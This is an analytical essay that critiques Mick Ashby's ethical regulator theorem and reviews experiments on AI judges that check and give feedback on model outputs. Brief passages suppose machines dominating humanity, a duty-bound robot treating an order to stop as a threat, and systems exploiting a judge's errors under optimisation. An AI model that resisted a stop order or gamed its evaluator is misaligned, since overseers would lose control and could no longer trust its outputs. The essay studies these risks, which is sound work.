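A doctor could meet all nine requirements as stated and still fail, so the requirements are not sufficient. Suppose there are ten diseases and a doctor has ten treatments, knows exactly what each one does, always chooses the best, is honest, keeps perfect records, and has patients who take their medicine. If none of the treatments cures the tenth disease, patients who have it will die. We could repair the variety requirement by demanding an acceptable response to every disturbance. But then the claim of sufficiency would be close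 to a truism, since a regulator that has a good response to everything, and always picks it and carries it out, will succeed. The 2022 paper comes closer to this stronger requirement when it recommends improving the quality of a regulator's variety, not the quantity.

The nine requirements have some value as a checklist. For each one, evaluators ask how the system could fail or be subverted, how to improve it, and whether it is adequate. Mick Ashby applies the list to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its software relied on a single sensor to tell whether the plane was climbing too steeply, and forced the nose down when the sensor failed. Asking how the "truth" requirement could fail or be subverted leads to that sensor, which a count of possible responses would have missed. He lists 15 problems that the method could have identified, but he already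 knew why the planes had crashed. A fairer test would give evaluators designs with faults unknown to them, and compare their results with those of engineers who used existing safety methods.

The ethical regulator theorem seems to have drawn no published criticism, although other authors do cite Mick Ashby's work. Yampolskiy lists the 2018 paper among his references, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) lists the 2020 one. Critics have paid more attention to the older good regulator theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes a debate over whether Conant and Ashby's paper shows what its title claims. Mick Ashby's "law of evil arguments" makes criticism uninviting by declaring that anyone who argues against making the world more ethical is "objectively unethical or evil", though a person can share that goal and still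 doubt the proof.

### A product of six numbers

Mick Ashby combines the first six requirements in an effectiveness function:

Effectiveness = Purpose × Truth × Variety × Predictability × Intelligence × Influence.

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect or optimal. According to Mick Ashby, if two regulators compete for control of a system, the one with the higher product is more likely to win. He also says it is "neither necessary nor possible to calculate meaningful numerical values" for comparing systems, and that the function is useful for the relationships it captures. But multiplying the factors assumes a specific relationship between them, and whether that relationship is the right one depends on the numbers.

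Suppose that candidate A is better informed and cleverer than candidate B, who has more money for advertising.

| | Purpose | Truth | Variety | Predictability | Intelligence | Influence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

B wins narrowly. Suppose we instead measure influence by the square root of each score. The scores still run from 0 to 1 and B still has more influence, but A's score becomes 0.55 and B's 0.95. The products are then 0.36 for A and 0.23 for B, so A wins easily. To know which candidate the function ranks higher, we would have to know whether B has three times as much influence as A or only 1.7 times as much, and Mick Ashby denies that anyone can calculate such numbers.

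The result also depends on how finely the author divides the requirements. A regulator that scores 0.9 on all six has an effectiveness of 0.53. If we split truth into "sensing" and "interpretation" and score each 0.9, effectiveness falls to 0.48, although nothing about the regulator has changed. Mick Ashby's 2017 conference paper of the same title left out purpose, so it had five factors, and it called the formula a "pseudo-metric". It set no upper limit on the influence that money can buy, so a rich enough candidate could beat anyone. The 2020 version caps influence at 1.

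Two sensible conclusions still hold under these changes of scale, and neither requires multiplying the factors. A regulator with a zero on any factor is useless. If no factor is zero, a regulator that is better than another on some factors and worse on none is more effective.

The way the product combines variety and truth conflicts with the law of requisite variety, which it is supposed to include. In the game with six disturbances, a regulator that could tell only odd from even gained nothing from its third response, but the product implies that this response should make it 50% more effective. When k = 1, the regulator is limited by either its responses or its information, whichever is scarcer, and adding more of the other doesn't help.

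### Whether ethics is a disadvantage

Mick Ashby includes ethics by replacing Variety in the function with (Variety − Ethics), because ethical rules remove some of the regulator's options. If only one of the two politicians is ethical, that politician has the smaller product. Mick Ashby concludes that the formula "captures the reality that politicians and businessmen who lie and cheat have an advantage".

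This is partly true. A dishonest politician can do everything an honest one can, and can also lie. All else being equal, the dishonest politician can therefore do at least as well, and will do better whenever a lie works and the truth does not. Similarly, if a bribe is the only way to get a building permit, an honest builder will not get one.

The subtraction implies more than this, because it makes every lost option a loss of effectiveness. In Ross Ashby's second table, where responses β and γ are enough to secure outcome a, a rule against α and δ would cut the regulator's options from four to two without making it less effective. A rule reduces effectiveness only if the regulator needed the options it forbids. Inferring lower effectiveness from fewer options confuses variety with capability, the mistake that Mick Ashby corrects in his example of the robber. The inference is also hard to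 reconcile with his point that the spacecraft would work better with fewer choices.

The 2017 paper limited the claim to cases "with all other things being equal", which they seldom are, and the 2020 version omits this proviso. Suppose a dishonest politician has ten options and an honest one has eight, but they are otherwise equal. By the formula, the honest politician is 80% as effective. If voters discover the lies and the dishonest politician loses more than a fifth of his or her influence, the honest one is more effective. Honesty can also bring new opportunities, as when a supplier delivers goods before payment only to firms that have always paid. Transparency should help a regulator show that it deserves such treatment, but the function has no term for transparency.

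Whether cheating pays therefore depends on how often other people detect it and how they respond. Mick Ashby complains that regulators fine banks less than the banks earn from their crimes, and he wants executives to face prison. If such penalties work, they reduce or reverse the disadvantage that he presents as a general fact in his formula.

### Superintelligent machines

Mick Ashby also sorts systems into six levels: simple, complex, ethical, superintelligent, "super-ethical" and "super-unethical". A super-ethical system is a superintelligent system that meets all nine requirements, and a super-unethical system is one that does not. He foresees two possible futures, one in which super-ethical machines protect humanity and the biosphere, and another in which super-unethical machines dominate humanity and destroy the biosphere. He concludes that people must build ethical systems before superintelligent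 ones, and that governments should outlaw superintelligent systems that fail to meet the requirements.

Ashby's law contributes almost nothing to this conclusion. Variety is one of the six requirements for effectiveness, and both kinds of superintelligence could meet it. They differ in ethics, integrity and transparency, which Mick Ashby added. He also assumes that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, that ethical rules will survive the process, and that machines without them will turn on people. For the last assumption he cites "inevitable ethical polarization pressures", which he does not explain. He also says that people will probably lose control of machines more intelligent than they are, but he does not derive this from the law.

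The definitions exaggerate the difference between the two futures. A superintelligent system that lacks only an audit trail counts as super-unethical, along with one that blackmails judges, though the first would not necessarily dominate anyone. A machine that faithfully enforced a dictator's laws could count as super-ethical, but that would not protect the people living under those laws.

It is also unclear how the rules would be kept in place. Mick Ashby suggests encoding the highest laws in hardware to make them "unhackable", but one of his tests for superintelligence is whether a system can redesign its own hardware. In the 2022 paper, he proposes an AI supervisor that manufacturers could add to any robot or AI. It would examine each intended action and veto those with unacceptable outcomes. However, it would predict outcomes using the main system's model of the world, so it would approve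 a harmful action that the model wrongly predicted to be harmless. The supervisor could also enforce a duty to help people in danger. In theory, he writes, this would oblige a robot to try to cure world hunger, poverty, homelessness and war. A robot with such a duty might treat an order to stop as a threat to the people it was helping.

The plan to build ethical systems first is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ethics is a disadvantage. If unethical regulators usually beat ethical ones, a super-unethical machine built later could overtake its super-ethical rival. The plan would then work only if the ethical machines had a large enough head start or governments enforced the ban on the others well enough, and the nine requirements give no way to estimate either.

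## An experiment that tests Ashby's requirements on AI judges

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) take five requirements from Ross Ashby's work and test them on AI judges. They work at a company called Hosho and used public datasets. An AI judge is a language model that checks another model's text. It is part of a regulator if a program sends the judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the text and that model revises it. Mick Ashby, by contrast, did not measure how much any of his nine requirements matters.

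Kumar and colleagues call a judge "informed" if it has the material that the answer had to respect, such as a source document or an instruction, and "blind" if it lacks that material. In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. The blind judge, which read only this answer, found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

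| Requirement from Ashby | What it means for a judge | How Kumar and colleagues test it |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable set, given first | The judge needs a statement of what counts as acceptable | Ask whether the answer meets every constraint, not whether it is good |
| Information about the disturbance, not only the error | The judge needs the source or instruction | Compare blind and informed judges |
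| Requisite variety | The judge needs enough material to tell defects apart | Supply none, some or all of the constraints |
| Channel capacity | The judge's reports must carry enough information | Compare scores, text and lists of failures |
| A model of the system | The judge must separate cases that need different verdicts | Substitute the wrong source |

The second requirement comes from Ashby's argument that a regulator can never be perfect if it learns of disturbances only through errors. The last comes from the good regulator theorem, which Kumar and colleagues read more carefully than Yampolskiy does.

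### Judges without the source

Kumar and colleagues gave three models 1,100 claims and asked whether a source document supported each one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Blind judges, which did not see the documents, scored between 0.565 and 0.587, while informed judges, which did, scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but without the documents it still scored lower than the cheapest judge did with them.

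*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports a more extreme result. Without the context, an AI judge rated low-effort and manipulative news summaries and peer reviews above honest ones.

The next experiment measured what happens when a model acts on the judge's reports. It used IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 answers subject to 1,664 constraints. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed each answer three times, and the model that wrote it revised it once using the report. IFEval's program then checked the constraints again, so no AI judge graded the result.

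| What the writer received | Constraints broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| A blind judge's report | 331 | −0.145 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 56 | +0.025 |
| An informed judge's report | 64 | +0.038 |
| A correct list of failures from the program | 13 | +0.059 |

The net change is the number of constraints the revision fixed minus the number it broke, divided by the total number of constraints. The blind judge's reports led the writers to fix 90 constraints and break 331, so the net change was (90 − 331)/1,664 = −0.145, a fall of 14.5 percentage points in the share that passed. Writers who received no report fixed slightly more (98) and broke far fewer. The damage also accumulated over three rounds of blind feedback on a subset of 300 answers, where the share of constraints that passed fell from 85.1% to 68.3%.

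This blind judge had no realistic chance of succeeding because it was not shown the user's request. In a later, exploratory run, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the request with the constraints removed, and the net change was still −0.080.

### Part of the instruction

To test requisite variety, Kumar and colleagues varied how many of the constraints the judge received, using the same 300 answers.

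| What the judge received | Net change | Constraints passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | −0.120 | 73.1% |
| A random 63% of them | +0.042 | 89.3% |
| All of them | +0.048 | 89.9% |

Giving the judge 63% of the constraints instead of none accounts for 0.162 of the total improvement of 0.168. One likely reason is that the writer had the full instruction throughout and already met 85% of the constraints. The judge could therefore do more harm than good, and most of the improvement came from no longer sending the writer false complaints. A judge with some of the constraints has actual requirements to check, and the writer can handle the rest.

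Another likely reason is that the partial condition withheld fewer constraints than intended. The answers averaged about 1.5 constraints, and a single constraint can't be split. For many answers, the "random subset" was probably the whole list, which would explain why the intended half came out at 63%. Kumar and colleagues also presented the partial list in a different form from the full instruction, and they ran the comparison only once. The comparison can't show whether 20% would have worked nearly as well.

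On these 300 answers, writers gained 0.059 when the program just told them to revise, without a judge, which was more than the 0.048 they gained from the fully informed judge. This fits the result, which Yampolskiy quotes from Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, that a controller can sometimes achieve a lot without any information. The single message "revise" repairs many different defects, so a judge has to improve on what that message achieves.

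On 300 arithmetic problems, the same message telling the writer to revise reduced the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a word limit by rereading the instruction but has nothing to check a finished calculation against, and so changes answers that were right. With an informed judge, arithmetic got slightly worse when the judge was Gemini (−0.020) and improved when it was Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.057).

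### Bits and accuracy

Many judges report only a score from 1 to 5. One such score can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and it carries that much only if the judge uses all five scores equally often. Gemini gave a 5 to 192 of the 298 answers it scored. If pᵢ is the share of answers with score i, the entropy of the scores was

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 1.56 bits.

Because 64% of the scores were 5, the entropy could not have exceeded 1.65 bits, however evenly the judge spread the rest. Such bunching is common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their scores cluster near the top of the scale and often tie.

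Under Ashby's law, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel, so one might expect reports with more bits to lead to better revisions. Kumar and colleagues compared several kinds of report on the 300 answers.

| Report | Satisfied constraints wrongly flagged | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint names from a fixed list | 60.5% | +0.013 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Not applicable | +0.036 |
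| Free text | 51.9% | +0.059 |
| Correct list of failures from the program | 1.2% | +0.074 |
| None, only "revise" | Not applicable | +0.059 |

The gains from the three reports that name constraints increased with the reports' accuracy, not with their number of bits. The program's list of failures led to the largest gain, although it took fewer different values than the judge's lists of defects.

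This ranking is weak evidence by itself. Three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the most accurate list came from the same program that graded the revisions. The gap between that list and free text was within the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues noticed the link with accuracy only after their original prediction had failed. They then predicted the link for two other datasets, and it held in both, again with three kinds of report in each.

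A rough calculation suggests that the judge's scores had enough capacity to identify which constraints failed. About 16% of the constraints failed in the full set of answers, so reporting whether one constraint failed takes at most 0.63 bits on average. With 1.5 constraints per answer, a perfect list of failures needs about 1 bit, and the scores had an entropy of 1.56 bits. An answer with two constraints has only four possible lists of failures, so five possible scores could identify the right one if the judge and the writer agreed on a code. The scores did not work as such a code, and some of their 1.56 bits may have been unrelated to the failures. Kumar and colleagues did not estimate the mutual information between the scores and the failures.

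*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had two models score news summaries from 1 to 5, then trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from the models' internal activity. For coherence, one model, Gemma 3, gave scores that agreed with the experts' at 0.50, while the classifier's agreed at 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both used a five-point scale, so the classifier did better with no more output capacity. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it learned from expert ratings. For consistency with the source, Gemma's own scores did better than the classifier's.

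In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer 2026), accuracy also seems to have mattered more than the number of errors found. A model solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and different reviewers accepted or rejected its solutions. When the model reviewed its own work, it caught 85% of the errors but rejected 35% of the correct answers, and its gain of six problems was not statistically significant. A model from another company caught only 56% of the errors but rejected 2% of the correct answers, and the total rose to 64. The difference between the two reviewers' final results was not significant either, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

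Finer reports can still help when judges' verdicts are used to train models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on true-or-false verdicts with training on ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if they all get the same mark. True-or-false verdicts often cannot separate the answers, so the number of possible reports did constrain training here.

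More capacity therefore improves regulation only when capacity is the limiting factor. Inferring better regulation from more bits is much the same mistake as inferring capability from variety.

### How well the judge fits Ashby's game

The five questions can show whether this experiment meets the theorem's conditions, though no experiment can test the theorem itself. The acceptable set is unusually clear, because a program decides whether an answer passes. The regulator is less clear, because the judge only reports and the writer acts. The writer has the instruction in every condition, so "no report" removes only one of the regulator's two parts.

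Kumar and colleagues treat the instruction as information about the disturbance, but on IFEval the disturbances are the writer's mistakes, and the instruction defines the acceptable set. Hiding the instruction removes the first three requirements in their list together, and the experiment with 63% of the constraints cannot separate their effects. The experiment also varied the information given to the judge, not the number of responses it had. The repeat number is well above 1, since "revise" alone repaired 98 failures, and nobody counted the disturbances. The mapping is overall an analogy, though a more careful one than most.

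One result does test a consequence of the mathematics. A judge that cannot distinguish two cases needing different verdicts must get at least one of them wrong. The same is true of a utility function that ignores intent. The answer about the second floor would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost, and a judge without the passages cannot tell whether they did. The gap between judges with and without the passages measures how often this matters in practice.

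The theory's numerical predictions did badly. Before the runs, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions in a private file, with no outside record of the date. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Four of the predictions were that measures such as the entropy of the possible answers would track the judge's performance from one item to the next, with a rank correlation of at least 0.15. The actual correlations ranged from −0.10 to +0.02. Kumar and colleagues report these failures and say that Ashby's ideas helped them decide where to look but should not get credit for the findings.

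Most of the other results come from tests of plausible design advice. Asking the judge whether an answer met every constraint reduced the share of satisfied constraints it wrongly flagged from 55% to 41%, but did not improve the revisions. Requiring it to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a separate test, giving the judge the wrong source raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9. Even a good reference summary, given to a judge of news summaries along with the article, lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, probably because it treated true statements missing from the reference as errors. Designers can use these findings, but would not have found them by working from Ashby's law.

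### From judging text to governing deployed systems

The experiments use short texts that a writer can revise without hurting anyone, and a program or an answer key settles most disputes. A company that runs an AI agent usually has neither advantage, because a payment may be irreversible and people may disagree about whether it was proper. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes panels of AI judges to monitor whether deployed models comply with the law, and treats disagreement among the judges as a possible sign of a legal grey area. A judge's findings in such an area can't be checked against a correct list of failures, because none exists.

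The system under review may also adapt to the judge. Wahi (2026) ran automated improvement loops on contracts and compliance documents for months, and concluded in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that optimisation leads systems to exploit a judge's errors. The paper recommends treating judges' verdicts as advice and basing decisions on mechanical checks.

The run in which the judge had the user's request but not the constraints comes closest to ordinary practice. A company may put its rules in instructions that only its chatbot receives, then ask a judge to review the conversation. Kumar and colleagues' results give the company good reason to show the judge those rules, and to check whether acting on the judge's reports works better than telling the chatbot to recheck its answer. The answer could differ by task, as it did between word limits and arithmetic.
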